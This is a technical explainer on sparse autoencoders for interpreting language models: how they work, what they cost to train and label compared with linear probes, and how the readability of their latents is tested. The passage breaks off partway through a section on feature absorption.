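# Are sparse autoencoder directions worth their cost?

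## What a sparse autoencoder does and what is in dispute

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. People can often label a direction, for example as "the Golden Gate Bridge", "sarcasm" or "an error in code". Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, began using SAEs widely in 2023. Since 2025 they have argued over what the directions stand for and whether SAEs, which take a lot of compute to train, do anything that a method needing less compute could not.

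### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much SAE work, the list has 2,304 entries.

Many of the network's units, called neurons, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. As a result, the obvious way to interpret such a list, checking which inputs make a neuron's value large, often fails. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

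A direction is a more flexible unit than a neuron because it can point along any mixture of neurons. It is a fixed vector with as many entries as the activation, and the dot product of the two measures how much of the direction the activation contains. Researchers can also add a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs, which is called steering. This changes what the later layers receive and so may change the output. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts are directions, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and cites counterexamples to the idea that every concept works this way.

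A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) sets out the superposition hypothesis, which is that networks fit in the extra concepts by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five concepts in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important concepts when all five were active most of the time, but stored more than two when each was rarely active. When directions overlap, a reading along one also picks up part of its neighbours, but this causes little error if few concepts are active at once.

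Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple case. If two concepts are stored on two neurons and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, although the two directions are still at right angles. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model that supplied the famous examples. The success of SAEs does not settle the matter either, because the same kind of method can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition, as Barez and colleagues point out.

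### The computation, step by step

Call the activation x, a list of d numbers. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix with m rows. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each row, adds a learned offset from b_enc, and applies σ, a function that turns most of the results into zeros. Each of the m entries of z belongs to one latent, the basic unit of an SAE, and a latent fires on a token when its entry is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation:

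x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the columns of the latents that fired, each scaled by the latent's entry in z, plus a constant vector. Each latent therefore has an encoder row, which governs when it fires, and a decoder column, which it adds to the reconstruction. The m columns form the dictionary, and m is its width. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a width of 73,728 for Gemma-2-2B, 32 times the length of the activation.

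Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large body of text:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the entries of z, none of which is negative, and it keeps z sparse. Researchers would rather penalise the number of latents that fire, but that number does not change when the weights change slightly, so it provides no gradient for training, and they use the sum instead. An SAE could lower the penalty without making z sparser by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening every column, so the usual recipe fixes each column at length one.

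The autoencoder is trained without labels. Afterwards, a person or another language model names a latent by reading the passages on which it activates most strongly and writing a short description.

Two figures summarise a trained SAE. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations around their mean:

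explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

It equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average activation every time.

### Three directions in a plane

A small example that can be checked by hand shows what an SAE can and cannot recover. Each activation has two entries, and there are three concepts, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues analyse. A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The SAE has exactly these directions as both its encoder rows and its decoder columns. It has no offsets, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero.

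| Concepts present | x | Before σ | z | x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| A at 2, B at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |
| A, B and C at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

When one concept is present, the SAE recovers it exactly, because σ sets the negative readings caused by overlap to zero. When A and B are both present, it underestimates A and misses B. When all three concepts are present at equal strength, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when no concept is present. The reconstruction error is then zero although the SAE has recovered nothing, so a perfect reconstruction does not guarantee that the SAE recovered the concepts.

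Reconstruction error would not single out these three directions either, because a dictionary of four directions along the axes (right, left, up and down) rebuilds every point of the plane perfectly. The sparsity penalty counts against the four-direction dictionary. For example, B at strength 2 is the point (−1, 1.73), which has a penalty of 2λ with the three directions and 2.73λ with the axes. Here the description with the lower penalty is also the true one. The hope behind SAEs is that the same holds inside a language model, but no term in the loss measures whether it does.

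The penalty has a side effect. With λ at 0.1, reading A correctly at 2 costs 0.2 in total. Reading it as 1.95 adds 0.0025 of error but brings the penalty down to 0.195, for a total of 0.1975, so training settles on the understated value. Several later designs are partly attempts to get rid of this shrinkage, and they differ mainly in σ:

- A ReLU SAE, the original kind, sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest to the penalty.
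- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each token and zeroes the others.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a whole batch, k per token on average, so that one token can use more latents than another.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and passes any value above it through at full size.
- A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss instead: as *VFUSE* (2026) sets it out, training adds up the errors of several reconstructions, the first from a short initial stretch of the dictionary and each later one from a longer stretch, which gives the early latents a reason to stay general.

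### Two cheap rivals

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for has simpler ways to find a direction. One is to train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that takes the model's activations as input. To build one for harmful requests, the researcher collects prompts labelled harmful or harmless, records the model's activation x on each, and fits a vector w and an offset b so that w · x + b is positive for the harmful prompts and negative for the others. The vector w is then a direction for harmfulness, or for whatever else separated the two sets of prompts.

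The difference of class means needs no fitting. The researcher averages the activations of examples that have the concept and subtracts the average for examples that lack it. The result works equally well for classifying and steering.

Both methods require someone to name the concept and gather examples of it first. An SAE requires neither, which is the main reason to use it alongside them. Barez and colleagues would use SAEs to find out which concepts are present, and probes or other supervised methods once the target is known. The SAE probe is a hybrid that uses labelled examples to choose one or a few latents and then classifies using only their values.

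### Four claims about a direction

Arguments about SAEs often conflate four claims that need separate evidence. A direction is readable if a short description predicts when its latent fires. It is causally useful if changing it changes the model's behaviour as intended, without side effects. It is predictive if it correctly classifies labelled examples that were not used to build the classifier, including examples of a new kind. It is worth its cost if, for a stated task, it beats the baseline (the best simpler method given the same data and effort) by enough to justify the cost of training. Shi and colleagues use six levels, from the mere presence of a concept in the activation to an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to, and they too do not assume that each level implies the next.

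A direction can be readable without affecting the answer it seems to explain. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two directions that both fired on the word "green" when researchers asked a model the colour of grass. They came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates what layers compute instead of copying one activation. The two looked alike by the usual descriptions, but suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second direction turned out to concern green as a numerical colour code, and it affected the answer when the researchers asked for the hex value of green. Readability is still somewhat related to usefulness. Across 90 SAEs, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between how readable an SAE was and how well it steered, where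 0 would mean no relation and 1 the same order on both.

The plane with three directions shows how a causally useful direction can fail to predict. If the later layers of that network respond to direction B, adding it has the expected effect. The latent for B is also a perfect detector on data where concepts appear one at a time, but it never fires on new data in which B always comes with A at twice the strength.

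The standard example for prediction and cost dates from 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built detectors of harmful requests. An SAE probe using about 20 latents worked well on held-out prompts similar to the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on those prompts and also on new kinds of prompt, where the SAE probe was distinctly worse. Even someone who needed to handle only the familiar kind would have had no reason to spend extra compute on an SAE, because the linear probes already detected those requests almost perfectly.

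### Three positions

On the most ambitious view, an SAE recovers, at least approximately, the concepts the model computes with. This view grew out of work at Anthropic, where Bricken and colleagues (2023) reported readable latents in a one-layer transformer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 fired on a typical token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The best argument for this view is how the latents behaved outside the SAE's training data. Some fired on the same concept in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE had seen only text, and turning them up changed the model's behaviour in line with their descriptions. An arbitrary way of dividing up text would be unlikely to generalise like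 this. But a few striking latents are weak evidence about millions of others, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their dictionary was incomplete and that they had no rigorous test of whether it captured the model's computation.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, notes that nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge sparse autoencoders by indirect scores, and two of the standard scores fell during training. Smith and colleagues go further and doubt whether a set of true concepts exists.

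A more modest position is that an SAE sorts activations into groups that people can look through, without claiming that these groups are true units. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" but recommends building a dataset whenever there is a specific thing to study. While preparing their data on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues used SAE latents to notice that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a classifier could have exploited. They added that they could plausibly have found this without an SAE, given more time. A defender of the modest position therefore has to show both that the groups make sense and that they lead to findings that a search requiring fewer resources would not have reached as quickly.

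The third position is that the field has put too much money and attention into SAEs, as Smith and colleagues speculated. Their team shifted its own effort to other work, though they did not call SAEs useless. They reasoned that such a large investment made sense only while SAEs had a good chance of transforming the rest of interpretability, and that if the chance had been good, cases in which SAEs beat simple baselines should have been easier to find. This position is compatible with the modest one, and the DeepMind team holds both. It conflicts mainly with the ambitious one, since a method that was getting closer to a model's real concepts would be worth pursuing through years of poor results.

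The unfavourable comparisons used tasks where the researcher already knew what to look for, which should favour methods that use labels. This weakens the case against SAEs, but less than it might seem, because the DeepMind team chose to test on new kinds of prompt where it expected SAEs to have an edge. It expected a few clean concepts to generalise better than a probe that could fit any accidental pattern in its training set, but the linear probes generalised better. Smith and colleagues also concede that fundamental flaws in SAEs are extremely hard to distinguish from fixable ones, so a better SAE could still reverse the result.

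## What a dictionary costs to train, label and use

Smith and colleagues wrote of the "major up front cost" of SAE training. Training can take less than an hour on one chip, or it can cost a sizeable fraction of what it costs to train a large language model. Someone also has to run the language model to collect activations, sometimes store those activations, and label the SAE's latents. Most of this work is done once per dictionary, but each use requires running the SAE on new text and having a person or AI agent read the results.

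### One layer of a small model

Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs of width 73,728 on 500 million tokens of text, using the 2,304-entry activations at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The encoder and the decoder each have one weight for every pairing of an entry with a latent, so

parameters ≈ 2 × 2,304 × 73,728 ≈ 3.4 × 10^8

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, compute the output, and the other four or so calculate how to adjust the weight.

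operations per token ≈ 6 × 3.4 × 10^8 ≈ 2 × 10^9

operations in all ≈ 2 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^18

This excludes the computation needed to run Gemma itself. *PULSE* (2026) puts one pass through Gemma-2-2B at about 5.2 × 10^9 operations per token, or 2.6 × 10^18 for 500 million tokens. Collecting the activations can therefore take more computation than training the SAE on them, although stopping the model at layer 12 of 26 saves roughly half of the collection work. Chanin found training on synthetic data much faster because it needs no language model.

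Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU. At the chip's peak speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, 3.6 × 10^18 operations would take a little over three hours. Chips seldom run at their peak and moving data also takes time, so a gap of this size is normal. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, each run costs about $24.

By that measure, training an SAE takes little compute, but few projects stop at one run, because nobody knows the best sparsity in advance. Korznikov and colleagues trained each architecture at five levels of L0, which comes to 60 hours instead of 12. Reported compute also varies widely for models of similar size. *SAEPO* (2026) reports 8.1 GPU-hours for an SAE on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 A100-hours for one on Qwen3-1.7B, with a dictionary 64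 times as long as the activation and 80 gigabytes of text, and 352 A100-hours for one on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the same text and ratio.

Testing can take more compute than training. Chanin spent about 84 H100-hours training 16 SAEs on language-model activations, and 500 to 650 H100-hours running benchmarks on snapshots of them. Someone who only wants to use a dictionary can skip most of this work, which is needed to find out how good the dictionary is.

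Training a linear probe takes far less compute. Smith and colleagues trained theirs on 4,046 prompts. If we assume 100 tokens per prompt, running Gemma-2-2B on all of them would take about 2 × 10^15 operations, roughly 1,700 times fewer than in the SAE example. Fitting the probe would add almost none. The labels also cost money, but an SAE probe needs the same ones.

### Every layer, and a larger model

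If the width stays at 32 times the length of the activation, the number of parameters grows with the square of that length. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with a width of 131,072 on Llama-3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. The table extends the arithmetic to that model and to every layer of both models, with 500 million tokens throughout.

| | Gemma-2-2B, one layer | Gemma-2-2B, all 26 | Llama-3-8B, one layer | Llama-3-8B, all 32 |
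|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE parameters | 3.4 × 10^8 | 8.8 × 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 3.4 × 10^10 |
| Operations to train the SAEs | 1.0 × 10^18 | 2.7 × 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^20 |
| Operations to run the model once | 2.6 × 10^18 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 8 × 10^18 | 8 × 10^18 |
| A100-hours at the speed of the 12-hour run | 12 | about 95 | about 37 | about 370 |

The last row is an extrapolation that assumes one pass through the model supplies activations for every layer, which requires enough space to store them. Separate runs for the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B would take 312 hours. A full set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B has more than three times as many parameters as the model itself, and a full set for Llama-3-8B has about four times as many as that model.

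### Gemma Scope and the satellite dictionaries

Google DeepMind has twice trained such sets and released them for free. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and selected layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs if versions with different sparsity are counted separately. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, 8 to 32 times as many as in the example above.

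Lieberum and colleagues put the total at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, while Google DeepMind (2024) put it at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so 20% is about 6 × 10^22. That is about 17,000 times the compute in the single-layer example when that example includes running the model.

They also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. At 32-bit precision, 8 billion tokens from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them by running the model again, so storage saves money when several SAEs will train on the same data. A researcher who already knows which settings to use can feed activations straight into training and store almost nothing. Storing all the activations in the single-layer example would take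 4.6 terabytes.

The second release covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both pretrained and chat versions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times the first release, and over 1 trillion trained parameters. Some of these parameters belong to transcoders and to models that span several layers, which are harder to train. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explain in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) that the computation for a multi-layer model would ordinarily grow with the square of the number of layers, because latents write to many layers at once. They made the growth roughly linear with code that skips inactive latents, and saved more time by starting from single-layer SAEs they had already trained.

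SAEs can also be very small. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained them on ready-made embeddings of satellite images, which describe each ten-metre square of land with 64 or 128 numbers. The median run took 22 minutes on one set of embeddings and 58 on the other, and all 108 runs together took 73 GPU-hours. Because the embeddings already existed, no model had to be run first. A typical SAE on the 64-number embeddings had about 130,000 weights, about 2,600 times fewer than the Gemma example. The 73 hours exclude evaluation, for which they used samples of pixels because scoring every SAE on all the test pixels would have taken more compute than training it.

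### Labelling

A language model usually writes the labels, and scoring them on other passages costs extra. In simulation, the older scoring method, a model predicts the latent's value on every token, whereas in detection it only identifies which whole passages contain the concept.

In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its method could label 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300 using Llama 3.1 or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Most of the saving comes from shorter prompts. In EleutherAI's tests, the older simulation method used about 24,000 prompt tokens, while the newer detection method used under 800. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the cost reduction at about 150-fold.

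Later prices are not uniformly lower. The table converts several of them to the 73,728 latents of the Gemma example.

| Labelling model and year | Work on each latent | Per 1,000 latents | For 73,728 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, 2024 estimate | Describe and score | $133 | $9,800 |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | Describe and score | $0.87 | $64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Describe and score | $5.67 | $420 |
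| GPT-4o-mini, 2025 | Describe | $0.22 | $16 |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Describe | $3.69 | $270 |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | Describe and score | $93 | $6,800 |
| GPT-4o-mini as an agent, 2026 | Describe, test and revise | $6 | $440 |
| Frontier model as an agent, 2026 | Describe, test and revise | under $125 | under $9,200 |
| Jev, 2026 | Score by detection | $0.58 | $43 |

The first two 2025 rows come from *Semantic Regexes* (2025), whose estimates cover about 295,000 latents across the 12 layers of GPT-2. The paper also gives a formula for the cost of a description:

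cost per latent = input price × (prompt tokens + tokens of examples) + output price × tokens written

EleutherAI's description prompts averaged 963 tokens, which costs about $160 per million latents with GPT-4o-mini. *Semantic Regexes* estimates a similar cost for the same model, about $220 per million.

Scoring a latent's description can cost far more than writing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 latents with GPT-4.1, including $5 for writing descriptions and $45 for scoring them with two tests of 100 examples each. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that detection scoring costs $58 per 100,000 latents with a scorer called Jev, compared with an estimated $588 with the usual Llama model. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models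 with Agents* (2026) costs 34 times as much as a single request to the same model because it makes 13 calls per latent to test and revise its guesses.

Many of these figures are projections, and actual costs can be higher. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the actual cost of judging latents from an SAE on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. Judging 141 latents cost $28.76, about 20 cents each, but only 17 were interpretable, so each interpretable latent cost $1.69. An earlier estimate was based on clear latents and understated the output by a factor of 2.2, because ambiguous latents drew much longer answers. A filter cut the cost to $0.33 per interpretable latent, but it found only nine and relied on two extra SAE training runs, which would probably have cost more than judging all 141.

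At almost every price in the table, labelling the whole dictionary costs more than the $24 of GPU time that trained it. But a user seldom needs every label, and only searching the whole dictionary by description requires them all. Smith and colleagues' detector of harmful requests used about 20 latents, and labelling them at 13 cents each would cost less than $3.

### Running the SAE and reading the results

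Computing all 73,728 latents takes about 3.4 × 10^8 operations per token, or 6.5% of a pass through Gemma-2-2B. Doing so at all 26 layers would take 1.7 times as much arithmetic as running the model. In practice, one or a few layers usually suffice, and the delay is small. *SAEPO* reports 1.2% to 1.4% more time per training step, and *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) reports less than 5% more when steering a medical vision-language model. With a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, monitoring a single latent requires only that latent's encoder row, so it takes as much computation as a linear probe. A TopK SAE must compute every latent to find the largest ones.

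Finding the right latents often takes more compute than training the SAEs. In the medical example, the whole process from collecting activations to identifying latents with a causal effect took about 27 GPU-hours, and training the SAEs accounted for less than one of those.

People are slower still, and at an invented rate of two minutes per latent, one person would need about 2,460 hours to read 73,728 latents, which is more than a year of full-time work. Reading the 20 candidates returned by a search would take only 40 minutes, but each new question requires another review, and in an audit the investigators' time can cost more than everything else.

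### Less data and less retraining

The obvious way to reduce training compute is to use fewer tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million, using four SAE designs and three language models. The table gives the results for a BatchTopK SAE with about 16,000 latents, an average of 80 active per token, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. "Loss recovered" is the share of the model's ability to predict text that remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The probing column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent, and the editing column scores whether changing one attribute leaves others unchanged.

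| Training tokens | Loss recovered | Automated readability | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.732 | 0.555 |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.833 | 0.787 | 0.540 |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.835 | 0.729 | 0.578 |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.821 | 0.765 | 0.573 |

When trained on a tenth of the data, the SAE recovers almost as much of the loss, and its other scores vary without a clear trend. But in the sparsest ReLU SAE of the same width, the editing score was 0.374 with 5 million tokens and 0.484 with 500 million. The scores are also coarse measures, as Chanin found, and individual latents need much more data to stabilize than the scores do.

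The saving is also smaller than it looks. Ghosh and colleagues ran the language model on the full stream of text and discarded most of the activations, which reduced the compute for training the SAE but not for running the model. Running the model on less text would reduce both, and would cut the 12-hour example to little more than an hour. But 50 million tokens sampled from a stream of 500 million come from many more documents than 50 million consecutive ones, so the results might not carry over. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes a method with a similar limitation. It trains the decoder on about 50 million tokens, compared with 4 billion or more for Gemma Scope, but first uses 500 million to estimate the statistics for rescaling the activations.

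Reusing an existing SAE is a safer way to reduce the training needed. To get SAEs suited to chat, Smith and colleagues tried both training new ones on conversations and finetuning the Gemma Scope SAEs on the same kind of data. Both methods improved their detectors of harmful requests, with no significant difference between them, so they recommend finetuning because it is easier. They tested only one task, and noise could have obscured a small difference. Still, McDougall and colleagues made the chat SAEs of Gemma Scope 2 by finetuning their pretrained counterparts.

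### How many questions pay for a dictionary

Let F be the fixed cost of a dictionary. Let g be the average net gain per question, meaning the value of the answer reached with the SAE minus the cost of running it and reading the results, less the same difference for the best baseline. After N questions the SAE has put its owner ahead by

N × g − F

This is above zero only when g is positive and N is greater than F / g. If g is zero, the owner never recovers F. If g is negative, each further question adds to the loss.

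The numbers in the following table are invented. Suppose an organisation spends $6,000 on a dictionary: $200 on GPU time, $400 on labels and $5,400 on an engineer's time. An answer is worth the same whichever method produces it, so g is the difference in cost per question.

| Case | F | Baseline, per question | SAE, per question | g | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own dictionary | $6,000 | $400 | $250 | $150 | 40 |
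| Own dictionary, better baseline | $6,000 | $300 | $250 | $50 | 120 |
| Own dictionary, best baseline | $6,000 | $240 | $250 | −$10 | Never |
| Public dictionary | $300 | $400 | $250 | $150 | 2 |
| Public dictionary, best baseline | $300 | $240 | $250 | −$10 | Never |

The choice of baseline matters more than any other entry. A researcher who compares the SAE with a $400 method when a $240 method exists will expect to break even after 40 questions, but will by then have spent $6,400 more than the cheaper method would have cost. The average saving per question, g, also has to include failures. If the SAE saves $400 on one question in four and wastes $50 on each of the others, g is $62.50, and the $6,000 dictionary needs 96 questions to break even.

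*SAEPO* describes a way of using SAE latents in reinforcement learning to decide which parts of a model's answer deserve credit. With the SAE, training on a single GPU reached the final training-set accuracy of GRPO, a common algorithm, in 1.35 hours instead of 5.66. That saves 4.31 hours per run, so the total saving exceeds the 8.1 hours spent on the SAE during the second run. Against a related algorithm, GSPO, each run saves 3.93 hours, and the total passes 8.1 hours early in the third run. The latents don't need labels for this use, so labelling adds no time. But these savings are relative to the unmodified algorithms, and the SAE would save nothing over a method that got the same speed-up without one.

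A public dictionary removes most of F for its users. The Gemma Scope releases are available to anyone under a permissive licence, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a width and sparsity for most purposes, so users don't have to search over settings. They still need time to learn the tools and, if the model has been trained further, may need to finetune the SAE. With F near zero, a small positive g is enough, so an SAE can be worth using even for people who shouldn't train one. Anyone deciding whether to train the next public set must still count the full F, but can include every user's questions in N.

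## Tests of readability

Nobody can check tens of thousands of labels by hand, so researchers test them automatically. They give a language model only the label and measure how well it predicts when the latent fires. A latent can score well on this test and still fail to fire on many instances of the concept in its label.

### How a label gets its score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they showed 40 short passages to Llama 3.1 70B, with marks on the tokens where the latent fired, and asked for a description. In the detection test, a scoring model then used the description to pick out which other passages made the latent fire. In a variant called fuzzing, the scorer saw passages with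 some tokens marked and judged whether those were the tokens where the latent fired.

Both tests treat the label as a classifier. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a test uses 200 passages. The latent fires on 100 of them, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop". It does not fire on the other 100, 30 of which contain "stop" in some other context. A hit is a firing passage that the label picks out, a miss is a firing passage that it leaves out, and a false alarm is a non-firing passage that it picks out. Precision is the share of picked passages that are hits, and recall is the share of firing passages that are hits. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-firing passages that the label leaves out.

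| Label | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100 | 0 | 30 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 30 near-misses make this a hard test. If the silent passages were a random sample of text, perhaps one in 100 would contain "stop", and the first label, which is too broad, would score 0.995. It would still be a poor guide to ordinary text, because Paulo and colleagues say a latent fires on under 0.01% of passages. In a million passages, the broad label would pick out those fewer than 100 and about 10,000 others. EleutherAI acknowledges that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. When it had a model write passages to fit each label, a significant fraction of the labels led to passages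 that did not activate the latent, although the model's writing may be part of the reason.

The scores agree fairly well with human judgement. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted passages, and the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. But a high score may partly reflect the scoring model's skill at spotting patterns. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) raise this objection to simulation, the older method, in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Paulo and colleagues also scored randomly chosen labels on the same passages, which shows how well a scorer does without a relevant description.

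### Weak activations and missed cases

Many labels are based on the passages where a latent fires most strongly. Paulo and colleagues tested labels for more than 500 latents on passages from every tenth of the range of activation strengths. Labels written from the strongest passages were concise and good at ruling out passages where the latent was silent, but they were less accurate on weak activations. Labels written from the whole range were more accurate there, though some were too vague to be useful. A test that uses only the strongest passages would miss this drop in accuracy, which matters to anyone who uses a latent as a detector and counts every value above zero as a detection.

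A latent can also fail to fire on passages that fit its label just as well as those on which it does fire, even when the label fits all of the latter. Such passages would count as false alarms in the table above, but a random sample rarely contains any. To create them, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent, without any label, and had the model write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

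Researchers tested a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, and 1,347 of the latents they examined had readability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the new passages were at fault, the researchers mixed some that had failed to activate a readable latent with real examples and unrelated text. Raters who did not know which was which judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

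Only 6% of the readable latents were this unreliable, but the sample probably makes the SAE look better than it is, because Tian and colleagues kept only latents that fired often enough to supply 15 passages and that still fired on short excerpts. This excluded 79% of the latents they drew. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

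### Unreadable latents that fire often

Researchers usually summarise an SAE by averaging the readability scores of latents drawn uniformly from the dictionary, which gives a latent that fires on half of all tokens the same weight as one that fires once in a million. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average weighted by frequency. If latent i has readability s_i and fires on a share f_i of tokens,

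frequency-weighted score = Σ f_i s_i / Σ f_i

Suppose a dictionary has 9,950 latents that score 0.9 and each fire on one token in 1,000, plus 50 that score 0.1 and each fire on 40% of tokens. The uniform average is 0.90. On a typical token, about 10 readable latents and 20 unreadable ones fire, so the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.37. Someone who looks up what is active on a particular prompt will mostly see unreadable latents. The uniform average is a better guide for someone searching the dictionary for a rare concept.

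When Smith and colleagues compared SAE designs on Gemma 2 9B, uniform averages of readability showed no clear pattern, but weighted averages fell as L0 rose for nearly every design. Within an SAE, latents that fired more often were less readable. The team then added a training penalty on latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. The penalty largely removed these latents, made reconstruction only slightly worse, and left weighted readability the same or better. But the team warned that it might just split an unreadable latent into several that fire less often and are no easier to read.

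### Feature absorption

One reason for missed cases is that a more specific latent can fire in place of a general one on some inputs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this "feature absorption". They studied it by asking Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words, a task where the right answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and looked for the latent whose encoder row was closest to it in direction. No Gemma Scope SAE classified first letters as well as the probes.

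At layer 3, latent 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", which the model can spell. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", was active instead. Suppressing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than suppressing any other latent. This effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lay along the "starts with S" probe and repeated the test. Latent 1085 had therefore been supplying the first letter as well as the word. Its direction overlapped with the probe only about a fifth as much as latent 6510's did, but it fired about five times as strongly.

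Training rewards this arrangement. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles, so that the activation for the word "short" is s + h. An SAE can represent it in two ways:

- With separate latents, one has direction s and the other h. Both fire at 1, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ.
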